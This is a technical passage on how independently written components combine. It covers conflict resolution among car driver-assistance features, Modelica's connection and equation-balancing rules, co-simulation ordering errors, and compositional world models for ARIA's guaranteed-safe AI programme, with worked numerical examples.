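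Bocovich and Atlee present their method as an alternative to "win/lose" resolutions, in which one feature's action survives and the others are lost. The steering rule is such an alternative. Under the acceleration rule, one request still wins in each cycle, but the winner depends on the requests' values, so it can change from one cycle to the next.

### When each variable is settled alone

Suppose a car is following a slow lorry and a lane-changing feature starts to overtake, requesting a steering angle to the left and an acceleration of +1.0 to match the faster traffic in the left lane. Headway control requests −2.0 because of the lorry. The acceleration resolver chooses −2.0, the more cautious request. The steering resolver receives only one request and carries it out. The car therefore moves into the fast lane while braking, which neither feature would have done alone.

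The 2014 rules have a similar problem. If the driver presses the accelerator while a safety feature brakes, the acceleration resolver favours the driver and the brake resolver favours the safety feature, so the engine and the brakes work against each other. Bocovich and Atlee acknowledged that brake pressure affects acceleration, but left such dependencies to future work.

*Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions* (Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee, 2017) introduced task features for manoeuvres that take many cycles and need to finish. A lane-changing feature must first get permission from the resolver of every variable it might change. The resolvers grant permission if no other task is running and no warning is active, then ignore ordinary requests from other features until the task ends. In the lorry example, the car would accelerate as it changed lanes. The driver or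 an emergency feature can still abort the task, but the lane-changing feature does not try to recover, so an abort halfway could leave the car between two lanes.

Curves need a different remedy because speed and steering matter together throughout the curve. A car at speed v on a curve of radius r has a sideways acceleration of v²/r, which Zibaeenejad and colleagues limit to 1.176 m/s² except in emergencies. At 90 km/h, or 25 m/s, on a curve with a radius of 300 metres, the acceleration is 625/300 = 2.08 m/s². The speed is legal and the steering keeps the car in its lane, but together they exceed the acceleration limit. In the 2017 design, the steering resolver sends its chosen angle to the speed resolver, which calculates the highest acceptable speed. In this example, that speed is √(1.176 × 300) = 18.8 m/s, or about 68 km/h.

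This information can flow in only one direction, because two resolvers that each needed the other's output would both wait. If engineers can't avoid a circular dependency, they have to merge the two resolvers or let one use a value from the previous cycle. The link makes the design somewhat less modular, because whoever writes the speed resolver has to account for steering. The features remain independent, though, and the number of links depends on the number of coupled variables, not the number of features.

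No general rule resolves the third problem. Anti-lock braking prevents wheels from locking, and traction control prevents them from spinning. They control different variables through the same brakes. Zibaeenejad and colleagues doubt that anyone could devise an acceptable default for features that fine-tune an actuator, the device that does the physical work. They leave these conflicts to a control program written with knowledge of the particular features. The default rules therefore don't cover the Prius failure, which both Waterloo papers cite as a motivating example.

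### Requests that alternate

A rule can choose a good action in every cycle and still produce a bad ride. Suppose the driver sets cruise control to 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 90 km/h. If speed limit control can only request a target speed, it acts when the car exceeds the limit and stops when the car is back under it. Cruise control then speeds the car up again, so the speed keeps fluctuating around 90 km/h.

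In the 2017 design, a feature can request a target value, a target rate of change, or a bound. Speed limit control sends an upper bound of 90 in every cycle, so the resolver applies it before the car exceeds the limit. In simulation, the car's speed rose and stayed close to 90 with much less fluctuation.

### Testing the rules in simulation

Zibaeenejad and colleagues tested the design in PreScan, a simulator that the car industry uses to develop driver-assistance systems. They started from 22 features that the supplier Bosch describes publicly and left out four that act directly on actuators, two that needed sensors the simulator lacked, and automatic parking, which was too complicated to implement. Of the remaining 15, eight could change the speed, two could steer and six could give warnings. Lane changing could both steer and change the speed.

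The most demanding run combined several interactions:

- The car starts at 75 km/h with cruise control set to 100 and a limit of 90. It speeds up to 90 and stays there.
- After 11 seconds, a car travelling at 80 km/h cuts in front. Headway control's request prevails, and the car brakes sharply until the gap is safe again, then settles at the other car's speed.
- After 15 seconds, the driver asks for a lane change. The resolvers refuse because another car is in the blind spot.
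- When the blind spot is clear, the driver asks again. The car changes lanes and returns to 90 km/h.

Zibaeenejad and colleagues also compared versions of their own resolvers. Adding bounds reduced fluctuations in every scenario, and adding rates of change helped the car restore a safe gap faster when another car was ahead. They did not compare the design with fixed priorities or with no resolution. Only lane keeping and lane changing could steer, and lane changing overrides lane keeping, so the steering resolver apparently never had to average two requests.

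Raghavan, Watanabe and colleagues (2018) compared the lowest-acceleration rule with their own resolver in *Property-Driven Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions*. Their resolver starts from a property the car should maintain, such as a time to collision above five seconds. In each cycle, it uses a model of the traffic to predict the result of each request, and chooses the request that satisfies the property best or violates it least.

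For example, a car travelling at 60 km/h is 12 metres behind one travelling at 50, so they would collide in 4.3 seconds. Cruise control requests +0.1 m/s² and speed limit control requests −0.45. Over the next four steps, cruise control's request gives a time to collision of 3.19 seconds at best, and speed limit control's request brings it back up to 4.59. Both fall short of five seconds, cruise control by 1.81 and speed limit control by 0.41, so the resolver chooses speed limit control's request. The lowest-acceleration rule would have chosen the same one.

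The two methods behave differently when the danger comes from behind. Raghavan and colleagues simulated three cars in a single lane, with the controlled car in the middle. They gave that car four features and ran four scenarios for each pair of features with each method. They describe two of the scenarios in detail.

| Conflict | Lowest acceleration | Chosen by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control and speed limit control, with a fast car approaching from behind | The car behind hits the controlled car at about 45 seconds | No collision |
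| Cruise control and partial braking, with a slow car in front as well | First collision at 17.5 seconds | First collision just after 20 seconds |

The rule in the first scenario is based on the idea that a slower car is safer, which is wrong when another car is tailgating. Prediction avoided the crash by alternating between the two features until all three cars were travelling at similar speeds. The property covers only collisions, so the resolver let the car exceed the limit that speed limit control was enforcing. In the second scenario neither method could prevent a crash, because both can only choose among the requests they receive.

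Prediction also needs much more information. The tests assumed that the cars behind and in front reported their speeds and accelerations by radio, and that a deterministic model could predict what they would do. With all four features active and a decision every 0.1 seconds, the resolver lengthened the simulation by 15 to 18 per cent.

### Giving up as little as possible

Choosing one request means ignoring the others, even when each feature protects something important. Kang, one of Raghavan's co-authors, later worked on a method that lets every feature keep part of what it needs. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with a drone carrying a donated organ to a hospital. One feature keeps the drone flying fast enough to arrive in time, and another lands it when the battery falls below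 40 per cent. If strong winds drain the battery below that level on the way, the first feature would keep the drone flying while the second would land it.

The method would lower the landing threshold just enough for the drone to deliver the organ, but never below 20 per cent, a limit the designer sets in advance. Each feature's requirement must be written in Signal Temporal Logic, a notation for describing how measured quantities change over time. A requirement in this notation is met or missed by a margin, measured at the worst moment. For example, if a drone must stay above 5 metres from second 0 to second 2 and its heights at seconds 0, 1 and 2 are 6, 3 and 5.5 metres, the margin is 3 − 5 = −2. Requiring this only at second 0 would raise the margin to 6 − 5 = +1, which weakens the requirement by 3.

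A designer can permit three kinds of weakening: moving a threshold, shortening the period over which a condition must always hold, and extending the deadline by which something must happen. When two requirements conflict, an optimisation program uses a model of the drone and its surroundings to find a sequence of actions that satisfies weakened versions of both, with the smallest total weakening.

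The total is a sum, so it doesn't depend on the order of the features. It does depend on units, because the published formula adds the margins without rescaling them. If one requirement is measured in metres and the other in percentage points of battery, changing metres to feet could change which one is weakened. The two case studies avoid this problem because only the landing requirement can be weakened in the first, and both requirements are measured in metres in the second, where a surveillance drone has to keep away from a pursuing drone and from the edge of the map.

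Chu and colleagues generated 25 random scenarios for each case and ran each scenario four times in a drone simulator, twice with weakening and twice with fixed priorities, preferring each feature in turn. On average, weakening satisfied the two original requirements better overall. This is unsurprising because the score uses the same kind of margin that the method optimises.

At the edge of the map, the worst margin was −22.26 with weakening and −46.26 with priorities. Weakening did better, but it was still far from the minimum the designers had set. Sometimes no permitted weakening could save the drone from the position it was already in, and the program then fell back on one of the original requests. Chu and colleagues concluded that the results did not support their hypothesis of a stronger guarantee for minimal requirements. They recommend priorities for critical features such as emergency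 braking, where even a small loss of performance is unacceptable.

Computation time is another obstacle for cars. The optimisation took 0.28 seconds on average, which was fast enough for the drone because its controller updated every half second. Raghavan and colleagues chose 0.1 seconds for cars, based on how often car control units typically send messages. At 100 km/h, a car travels almost eight metres in 0.28 seconds.

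Later work hasn't settled these questions. A follow-up, *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (2024), relaxes requirements so a system can cope with a disturbance and then recover. The *Publications* list of Kang's research group, CMU SODA, includes no 2025 paper on weakening requirements to resolve feature interactions. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (2026) describes a tool that corrects requirements using recordings of a system's behaviour. The tool gave useful results on twelve requirements from six case studies, but the paper leaves to future work the cases where several requirements apply at once. Engineers of mobile networks face a similar choice when independently written control programs adjust the same equipment. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in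 Open RAN* (2026) describes methods that select, prioritise, coordinate or combine the programs' actions.

### What engineers must supply in advance

Precedence, variable rules and weakening need different things from engineers before the system runs.

| | Precedence | One rule per variable | Weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | An order for every pair of features whose order matters | A rule for each shared variable and a category for each request | A formal requirement for each feature, limits on weakening, and a model of the surroundings |
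| New feature, existing variables | Compare it with the other features | Choose categories for its requests | Write its requirement and limits |
| New feature, new variable | Compare it with the other features | Also write a rule if features share the variable, and check what else it affects | Also extend the model |

Bocovich and Atlee point out that a precedence order for n features may require a developer to consider up to n! sequences, although sorting features by category greatly reduces that work. Adding a feature to their own scheme doesn't require revisiting earlier categories. Engineers can also use a search program to repair an unsatisfactory integration. In *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (2020), such a program removed the unwanted failures from two industrial systems with four features in less than 16 hours. A new feature would presumably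 require another search.

Bocovich and Atlee acknowledge that a new feature might require a different rule for a variable. For example, a supplier might add a feature that speeds the car up to escape a tailgater. Under the lowest-acceleration rule, any lower request from the same category would override it, so it would fail whenever speed limit control was also active. In the 2017 design, the supplier could label the feature's requests as emergencies, and the resolver would then ignore speed limit control. But if emergency braking acted at the same time, the resolver would again choose the lower value, even if the tailgater was the greater danger.

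## Modelica: a library of physical models with rules for joining them

Bocovich and Atlee had to choose a rule for each variable in a car, and adding a new feature can reveal that they chose badly. In a physical system, some of the rules are laws of physics. For example, where three wires meet, the currents flowing out of the junction add up to zero, whatever the wires are connected to.

Modelica is a language for modelling machines, circuits and buildings that relies on rules for joining component models. Its development began in 1996, and the non-profit Modelica Association publishes it. The *Modelica Language Specification* (2026) explains that an engineer takes components such as a resistor or a hydraulic cylinder from a library and draws lines between them. Each component ultimately consists of equations. A program called a translator gathers these, adds equations for the lines and prepares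 them all for a solver. A large model can have more than a hundred thousand equations. Different teams write the components, so Modelica's libraries are a working example of what some proposals for guaranteed-safe AI call for.

### Equal voltages and cancelling currents

A connector is a point where one component can join another. An electrical connector has two variables, voltage and current. Voltage is a potential variable, so the translator sets it equal across all connected parts. Current is a flow variable, so the translator makes the currents sum to zero. Connectors for other kinds of physics work the same way.

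| Kind of connection | Potential variable (equal) | Flow variable (sums to zero) |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | Voltage | Current |
| Heat | Temperature | Heat flow rate |
| Rotating shaft | Angle | Torque |
| Fluid | Pressure | Mass flow rate |

The library guide on the software company Altair's website derives such rules by treating the junction as a volume that shrinks to zero. A junction with no volume can't store heat, for example, so all the heat that flows in must flow out.

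Suppose a 12-volt source feeds a 4-ohm and a 6-ohm resistor in parallel. Modelica counts a flow as positive when it enters a component, and the flows at a connection must sum to zero. The resistors take 12/4 = 3 amps and 12/6 = 2 amps, so the source's current is −5 amps, which means it delivers 5. If the engineer adds a 12-ohm resistor in parallel, the sum gains a 1-amp term and the source delivers 6 amps. The engineer doesn't have to edit the source or the first two resistors.

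The connection can't create energy either. The power entering each component is its voltage times its current. The voltages are equal, so the total power is the shared voltage times the sum of the currents, which is zero.

The order in which the engineer draws the lines has no effect. The translator merges all connected points into one set, so joining A to B and then B to C gives the same set as joining C to B and then B to A. Addition then gives the same total in any order, as it did for steering requests. The Modelica Association's *Connectors and Connections* preserves this for number types that library authors define. To use such a type for a flow variable, the author must define addition, negation and zero for it, and all three must obey the usual algebraic laws.

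In DFC, precedence matters because a box receives a signal before its neighbour does and can absorb it. Precedence between Modelica components would have no effect, because a model's equations all hold at the same time. *Modelica Language Specification version 3.7-dev*, a draft, sets no order among them. The solver can use the resistor's equation, u = R × i, to find the current from the voltage or the voltage from the current, depending on the rest of the circuit.

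Commands need a different rule, because a controller's instruction to open a valve has a sender and a receiver, and adding two instructions together might make no sense. Modelica allows at most one source in any set of connected signals. If an engineer wired the outputs of cruise control and headway control to the same engine input, the translator would reject the model. The engineer would have to insert a component that combines the two requests and choose the rule for combining them, as Bocovich and Atlee did.

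### Counting the equations in a resistor

A solver needs as many equations as unknowns. In earlier versions of Modelica, according to *Balanced Models in Modelica 3.0 for Increased Model Quality* (Olsson, Otter and colleagues, 2008), tools often couldn't identify the faulty component when a finished model had too many or too few equations, because no rule fixed how many equations each component should have.

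The Modelica Association's *ModelicaReference.BalancedModel* gives an example with two unknowns, x and y. One component contains the equations x = 2 and y = 2/x. Another author's template has a slot for any component of this type and adds the equation y = time. Putting the component in the slot gives three equations for two unknowns, and y has to equal both 1 and the time. Each part is defensible, because the first author gave x a default value and the second supplied the equation that a component without a default would need. Modelica 2.2 accepted both parts but failed on the combination. Modelica 3.0 rejects the template, whichever component goes in the slot.

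It does so by requiring every complete component to be "locally balanced", meaning that it has as many equations as unknowns before anyone uses it. A resistor with ends a and b has five equations and five unknowns: a voltage and a current at each end, and the voltage u across it.

| Equation | Source |
|---|---|
| u = a.v − b.v | The resistor: u is the difference between the voltages at its ends |
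| a.i + b.i = 0 | The resistor: current that enters at one end leaves at the other |
| u = R × a.i | The resistor: Ohm's law |
| One equation for a.i | Whatever the engineer connects to end a |
| One equation for b.i | Whatever the engineer connects to end b |

If the author forgets the first equation, the resistor has four equations for five unknowns. The translator can report the fault in the resistor itself, even if no circuit contains it yet.

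The count relies on each connection supplying exactly one equation per flow variable, which holds only if each connector has as many potential variables as flow variables. Suppose N components meet at a point, and each connector has f flow variables and p potential variables. The connection generates f sums and (N − 1)p equalities. If every component needs e equations from outside, then N × e = f + (N − 1)p must hold for every N. For N = 1, a connector with nothing attached, the translator sets the flows to zero, so e = f. For N = 2, 2e = f + p, so p = f as well. Modelica therefore requires p = f, so a shaft connector with an angle, a speed and a torque is illegal because it has two potentials and one flow.

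Olsson and colleagues prove that a model built only by connecting balanced components is itself balanced, so it is enough to count each component's equations and unknowns once. DFC's transparency condition also needs only one check per part, but that check must cover everything a program might do, not just compare two counts.

The arithmetic has some gaps. The number of equations can depend on a component's settings, such as the length of a list, and a translator only has to check the settings actually used. Olsson and colleagues also found the version 3.0 rules incomplete for three-dimensional mechanics, where a connector describes an orientation with nine numbers that aren't independent. The current specification adds a term to the count for such connectors.

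### Two batteries and no answer

If an engineer connects a 12-volt and a 9-volt ideal voltage source in parallel and earths their lower ends, the two sources, the earth connection and the whole circuit are all balanced.

| | Unknowns | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| Voltages | 7 | 8 |
| Currents | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

The number of equations equals the number of unknowns, but there is one equation too many for the voltages and one too few for the currents. Both sources fix the voltage between the same two points, so the equations require 12 to equal 9. If the second source also supplies 12 volts, the equations no longer conflict, but they don't determine how much current circulates between the sources, so the circuit has infinitely many solutions.

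Olsson and colleagues give a similar case, an ideal source connected to a short circuit, which forces the voltage to zero. They state that balance is necessary but not sufficient for a simulation. The Modelica Association warns that components without such a fault can produce one when combined.

An ideal source fixes the voltage by leaving out the internal resistance that real batteries have. With 0.1 ohms in each battery, the 3-volt difference drives 15 amps from the stronger into the weaker, both have 10.5 volts at their terminals, and the solution is unique. Leaving out the resistance is harmless in most circuits. It is a mistake only when the source is connected to a component that makes the same simplification, and the connector has no variable that shows whether a component does so.

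Tools can detect the clash by trying to pair each equation with its own unknown, which fails when eight equations must be paired with only seven voltages. But this checks the finished circuit, so it gives no guarantee by construction. The check also doesn't use parameter values. If a battery model has internal resistance as a setting, the current appears in the battery's equation and the pairing succeeds, even when a user sets the resistance to zero in both batteries and recreates the impossible circuit.

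Stricter rules could exclude some of these failures. Banning ideal sources would fix this example but would remove a useful component. Olsson and colleagues point out that deciding whether such a system of equations has a solution is NP-hard in general. Rules that guaranteed a solution, for instance by permitting only convex equations, would be too strict for practical modelling. Olsson and colleagues instead chose a modest guarantee that a translator can check quickly, which seems the right choice for a general-purpose language.

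### Two kinds of air in one pipe

Both batteries at least followed the same physics. The specification includes a simple model of air for fluid components. It calculates heat content per kilogram as h = 1005.45 × (T − 298.15), where T is the temperature in kelvin, so air at 25 °C has a heat content of zero. Suppose another supplier uses the same formula but subtracts 273.15 instead, which puts zero at 0 °C. An engineer then joins a tank from one library to a pipe from the other through connectors that pass pressure, mass flow and heat content.

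The names, units and number of variables all match, and both components are balanced. The connection sets the two heat contents equal, say at 50,000 joules per kilogram. Every equation then holds exactly, but the model puts the same air at about 75 °C in the tank and about 50 °C in the pipe, an error of 25 degrees.

Each formula also has a limited range. The heat capacity of real air rises with temperature. Heating a kilogram from 300 K to 1,000 K takes about 746 kilojoules according to standard tables, but the simple model gives 704. An engineer who tested the component in a ventilation system would find no fault, but in a gas turbine it would be off by about 6 per cent.

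Modelica lets authors guard against both errors. An author can name the fluid in a variable's `quantity` label, and the translator will reject connections between variables whose labels differ. An author can also give a variable a minimum and a maximum, and the simulation can then report any value outside them. The label and the limits are optional, and a blank label matches anything. The label would catch air joined to water, but it would catch the two kinds of air only if the suppliers had named them differently. The protection therefore depends on what authors declare, much as DFC's inhibit message works only if features send it.

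### Simulators that take turns

A Modelica translator works with the equations of every component, but suppliers may want to keep their equations secret. Engineers also use different simulation programs for engines, electronics and so on. The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) is a standard for connecting models from different suppliers and programs. According to *Integrating SystemC TLM into FMI 3.0 Co-Simulations with an Open-Source Approach* (2025), a supplier packs a model into an archive that contains a description of its inputs and outputs and a compiled program. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships. Because the models are compiled, users can't search their equations for a second ideal source.

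FMI's most common mode for systems that combine software and machinery is co-simulation, in which each unit has its own solver. A program called an orchestrator runs them together:

1. It gives each unit the latest values of its inputs.
2. Each unit simulates a short interval, the macro step, by itself. It has to estimate how its inputs change in the meantime, and the simplest estimate is that they stay constant.
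3. The orchestrator reads the outputs and starts the next step.

The equations at the connections now hold only when the units exchange values, so the order in which the units are stepped can change the answer. The tutorial *Co-simulation of Continuous Systems* (2018) describes the main alternatives. A Jacobi orchestrator steps every unit using values from the last exchange, so the order doesn't matter and the units can run in parallel. A Gauss-Seidel orchestrator steps the units in sequence so that later ones can use the new outputs of earlier ones, and it is generally more accurate.

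For example, a 1 kg mass is attached to a frictionless spring with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre, and the spring is stretched by 1 metre and released. One unit simulates the spring and tracks the position, and the other simulates the mass and tracks the velocity. The table shows the results after two macro steps of 0.1 seconds, when each unit holds its input constant during a step.

| Steps first | Position (m) | Velocity (m/s) | Energy (J) |
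|---|---|---|---|
| True solution | 0.980 | −0.199 | 0.500 |
| Both at once | 0.990 | −0.200 | 0.510 |
| Spring | 0.990 | −0.199 | 0.510 |
| Mass | 0.970 | −0.199 | 0.490 |

When both units step at once, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + 0.1² = 1.01. After 10 seconds, the energy is 2.7 times its initial value, although neither unit contains a source of energy. If the units take turns, the energy stays within about 5 per cent of its true value whichever goes first, but the positions depend on the order.

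Inci, Croes and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect and Selection of Solution Sequence in Co-simulation*, compared both solution orders with the exact solution for a system of two masses. Each mass was attached to a wall by a spring and a damper, and another spring and damper joined the masses. When every mass, stiffness and damping constant was 1, one order gave smaller errors for most of the run. With a first mass of 100 kg and a much stronger coupling, the more accurate order changed several times before one order stayed more accurate after 2.3 seconds. Displacing the second mass at the start instead of the first also changed the errors considerably.

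A fixed precedence between the two units would therefore sometimes have been wrong. Inci and colleagues wrote a program that estimates the error of each order during the run and switches between them. In tests on 6,561 combinations of settings, it averaged 0.985 on a scale from 0, if it always had the largest error, to 1, if it always had the smallest.

That figure is too optimistic. *Error Estimators for Adaptive Scheduling Algorithm for Serial Co-simulation* (Inci, Desmet and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, varied the settings much more widely, with masses up to 100 kg instead of 1 kg. The average fell to 0.62, where 0.5 means an error halfway between those of the two fixed orders. Deliberately choosing the order with the worse estimate scored 0.28, so the estimates do carry information. Both studies had only two units and therefore only two orders. For larger systems, *Optimal Trigger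 Sequence for Non-iterative Co-simulation* (Holzinger and Benedikt, 2019) treats the choice of sequence as a travelling-salesman problem, which is finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

### Lost water and added energy

Shorter macro steps usually reduce these errors. *An efficient co-simulation and control approach to tackle complex multi-domain energetic systems* (2025) advises users to check that their results don't depend on the step length. This check is sensible, but many orchestrators vary the step during a run, which can introduce another error.

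Kyllingstad (2025), in *Co-simulation errors due to step size changes*, simulated two reservoirs joined by a pipe, with one unit for the first reservoir and another for the second reservoir and the pipe. The second unit calculated the flow continuously, but the first received the flow value only when the units exchanged data and held it constant until the next exchange. The amount of fluid leaving one reservoir therefore differed slightly from the amount entering the other, so the simulation gained or lost some fluid.

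Kyllingstad shows that each change of step adds an error of about half the flow multiplied by the change in step length. If the flow is 1 unit per second and the step shrinks from 0.01 to 0.001 seconds, the change adds about 0.0045 units. Later changes of step may cancel this error, but not if the flow has died down by then. In the test, a run that switched between the two step lengths ended with a larger discrepancy than one with a fixed step. Kyllingstad recommends limiting abrupt changes of step and starting with the smallest step. In a single Modelica model, the connection equation would make the two flows equal at every moment, so only the solver's small errors would remain.

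In *Early-Terminable Energy-Safe Iterative Coupling for Parallel Simulation of Partitioned Port-Hamiltonian Systems*, Wei, Tao and colleagues (2026) try to recover that kind of guarantee for separate units. They start from Modelica's connection rule, that potentials are equal and flows sum to zero. In each macro step, the units exchange trial values for several rounds before moving on. Wei and colleagues prove a limit on how much the stored energy can grow in a step, however few rounds there are. With more rounds, the result approaches that of a single solver for the whole system. In tests on two coupled oscillators with between 0 and 50 rounds, the energy exceeded the limit by no more than rounding error.

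The proof assumes that no unit gives out more energy than it has received and stored. Each unit's response to a change in input must also meet a stricter mathematical condition, which Wei and colleagues checked in their test only at sampled points. The limit applies to each step separately, so it doesn't by itself bound the energy added over a long run. The method also has to run a unit through a trial step and then restore its earlier state. Suppliers of sealed units would have to build in that ability and vouch for the energy conditions, since customers can't inspect the equations.

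## Libraries of world-model components

Engineers combine simulation units from several suppliers to get accurate predictions. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI would use combined models to prove that an AI system is safe, which is more demanding.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, combine the world model, which describes the AI system's effects on the world, with two other components:

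- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls the cooling of a large battery. The specification could limit the battery's temperature, and the world model would predict that temperature for each cooling setting. The verifier would have to show that the system never chooses a setting that breaks the limit. Without a world model, the verifier could check only the system's inputs and outputs, such as whether the setting ever falls below some number.

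Because the proof is about the model, a mistake in the model can make the proof worthless. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to include too many possible outcomes rather than too few. They also calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90%.

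Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law rank higher still. Auditing and proving both get harder as a model grows, which is the main argument for building it from components. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using approximate models as modules of one another, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. A verifier could also split a proof about a whole system into smaller proofs about its parts.

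### Two exact models and a wrong answer

Suppose one author supplies an exact model of the heat a battery gives off, which is 100 watts plus 6 watts for every kelvin the battery is warmer than the room. Another author supplies an exact model of the cooling system, which removes 10 watts per kelvin.

The assembler, the program that joins the heat and cooling models, can find a consistent answer by solving their equations together. If w is the battery's warming above room temperature in kelvin, then 100 + 6w = 10w, so w is 25. Running each model once, in order, gives an inconsistent answer. The heat model starts with the battery at room temperature and gives 100 watts, and the cooling model then gives a warming of 10 kelvin, at which it would remove 100 watts. But according to the heat model, a battery 10 kelvin warmer than the room gives off 160 watts.

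The assembler could also feed each result back into the heat model and run the pair again. The table shows the warming in kelvin after each pass for this cooling system and for a weaker one that removes 5 watts per kelvin.

| Cooling | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Equations solved together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 W per kelvin | 10 | 16 | 19.6 | 21.8 | 25 |
| 5 W per kelvin | 20 | 44 | 72.8 | 107.4 | −100 |

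With the weaker cooling, one pass gives a reasonable-looking 20 kelvin, but the battery has no steady state. Each extra kelvin adds 6 watts of heat and only 5 watts of cooling, so the temperature keeps rising. If the battery takes 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin, it passes 20 kelvin above room temperature after about three minutes and would reach 172 after 17 minutes. The −100 in the last column satisfies 100 + 6w = 5w, but it describes a battery that absorbs heat and is far colder than the room. A Modelica translator solving for a steady state would also return −100, unless an author had set a minimum.

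The error matters more when an AI system chooses the setting. Suppose the specification allows 20 kelvin of warming and the system looks for the least cooling that complies. The one-pass model gives exactly 5 watts per kelvin, so the verifier would certify a setting that destroys the battery. The joint solution gives a minimum of 11. Testing the two models separately would never reveal the fault, and an ε estimated from those tests would be zero.

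### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is trying to build tools for this kind of modelling through a programme that started in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. The programme has £59 million, according to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*.

David Dalrymple, its first director, originally planned to spend £18 million on machine learning so that specialised AI systems could use the tools. ARIA cancelled that part in 2025 and moved the money to the tools themselves. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so ordinary progress would probably supply the abilities a dedicated team would have developed. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on software that controls physical equipment,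 but existing projects continue to their scheduled end. It put £22 million into eight projects that use AI to prove software and hardware secure. Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who remains as an adviser.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, keeps the original ambition for modelling. Modellers use many languages, such as differential equations for physical change and Petri nets for processes that consume and produce things. The programme aims to develop one mathematical foundation in which people can express and combine them all. Its planned outputs are a definition of the languages, operators for composing models, and a "library of composability results", theorems about what remains true when models are joined. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, on which the database language SQL is based.

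These are still aims. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded theory teams, which together are meant to produce a single definition as long as a dissertation. Some pieces already work. For example, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply business, then built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes.

Ammann also lists CatColab, a shared workspace for formal models, among the works behind the programme's thinking. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) describes the first version that let users place one model inside another. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) reports that by June users could join models by sharing variables in every modelling language in the tool. Stock-flow diagrams, which show quantities and the rates at which they change, were the last to gain this feature.

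Suppose one author models an epidemic in which 10% of infected people recover each day, and another models hospitals that admit 5% of infected people each day. If a user joins the diagrams at the shared stock of infected people, 150 out of 1,000 leave it on the first day. That is correct if the two rates count different people. But if the epidemic's author estimated the 10% from everyone who left the stock, including those admitted to hospital, the correct number is 100. The joined model then counts 50 people twice, even though both diagrams are well formed and the tool joins them correctly.

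### Wiring as a separate object

Much of this work uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things combine. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, distinguish a system, its interface, and the pattern that connects several interfaces. The heat model's interface, for example, has a temperature as input and a heat flow as output. A system interacts with its surroundings only through its interface.

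An operad is a collection of such patterns with a rule for plugging one pattern into a slot of another. A pattern w that joins systems with interfaces I₁ to Iₙ into a system with interface J has the form

w: I₁, …, Iₙ → J

An algebra of the operad assigns to each interface the set of systems that have it, and to each pattern a function that turns component systems into the combined system. The algebra has to respect plugging, so joining the battery to its cooling and then adding a model of the building gives the same result as joining all three at once. This law rules out by construction the problem Zave pointed out, that features can behave differently when engineers group them differently. The order in which the components are listed doesn't matter either, because the pattern specifies which output goes to which input.

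This guarantees that the combined system is well defined, including the battery with weak cooling. It doesn't by itself guarantee that a property of the whole follows from properties of the parts. A result showing that it does is called a compositionality theorem. Libkind and Myers say that modellers can't always work out everything the whole does from what its parts do, but can often derive some of it and study the difference.

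Their "double" operads add maps between systems to ordinary operads. A map can relate a detailed model to a simpler one, or pick out a behaviour such as a steady state. When systems are combined, their compatible maps combine too. In the battery example, a steady state of the heat model and one of the cooling model are compatible only if they have the same temperature and heat, which happens at 25 kelvin and 250 watts. With weak cooling, the only match is at −100 kelvin, which is meaningless. A match does not show whether a battery that starts at room temperature will ever reach the steady state.

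### Promises that depend on each other

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, a paper that ARIA funded, address that gap. Each component comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. The component has a state, its output depends only on that state, and its input changes the state for the next step. To certify a component, its author must show two things:

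- If the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe.
- If the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee.

The wiring also needs a certificate, which must establish that the parts' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply every part's assumption and the whole system's guarantee. Capucci and Myers prove that certified parts joined by certified wiring form a certified whole.

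Suppose the heat model's author guarantees at most 250 watts of heat, assuming warming of at most 25 kelvin. The author of the stronger cooling model guarantees at most 25 kelvin of warming, assuming at most 250 watts of heat. Each guarantee supplies the other's assumption. An input affects only the next state, so the argument isn't circular. If both limits hold at one step, they hold at the next, so a system that starts within both limits stays within them.

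Suppose the weaker cooling model comes with a promise that warming will stay within L kelvin. The lowest heat limit that can then be guaranteed for the heat model is 100 + 6L watts. At that heat, the cooling model allows 20 + 1.2L kelvin of warming, which is always more than L. No choice of L works, so the assembler can't certify the wiring. The assembler can tell this from the promises alone, without seeing either author's equations. By contrast, Modelica's rule of counting equations and unknowns would accept both batteries.

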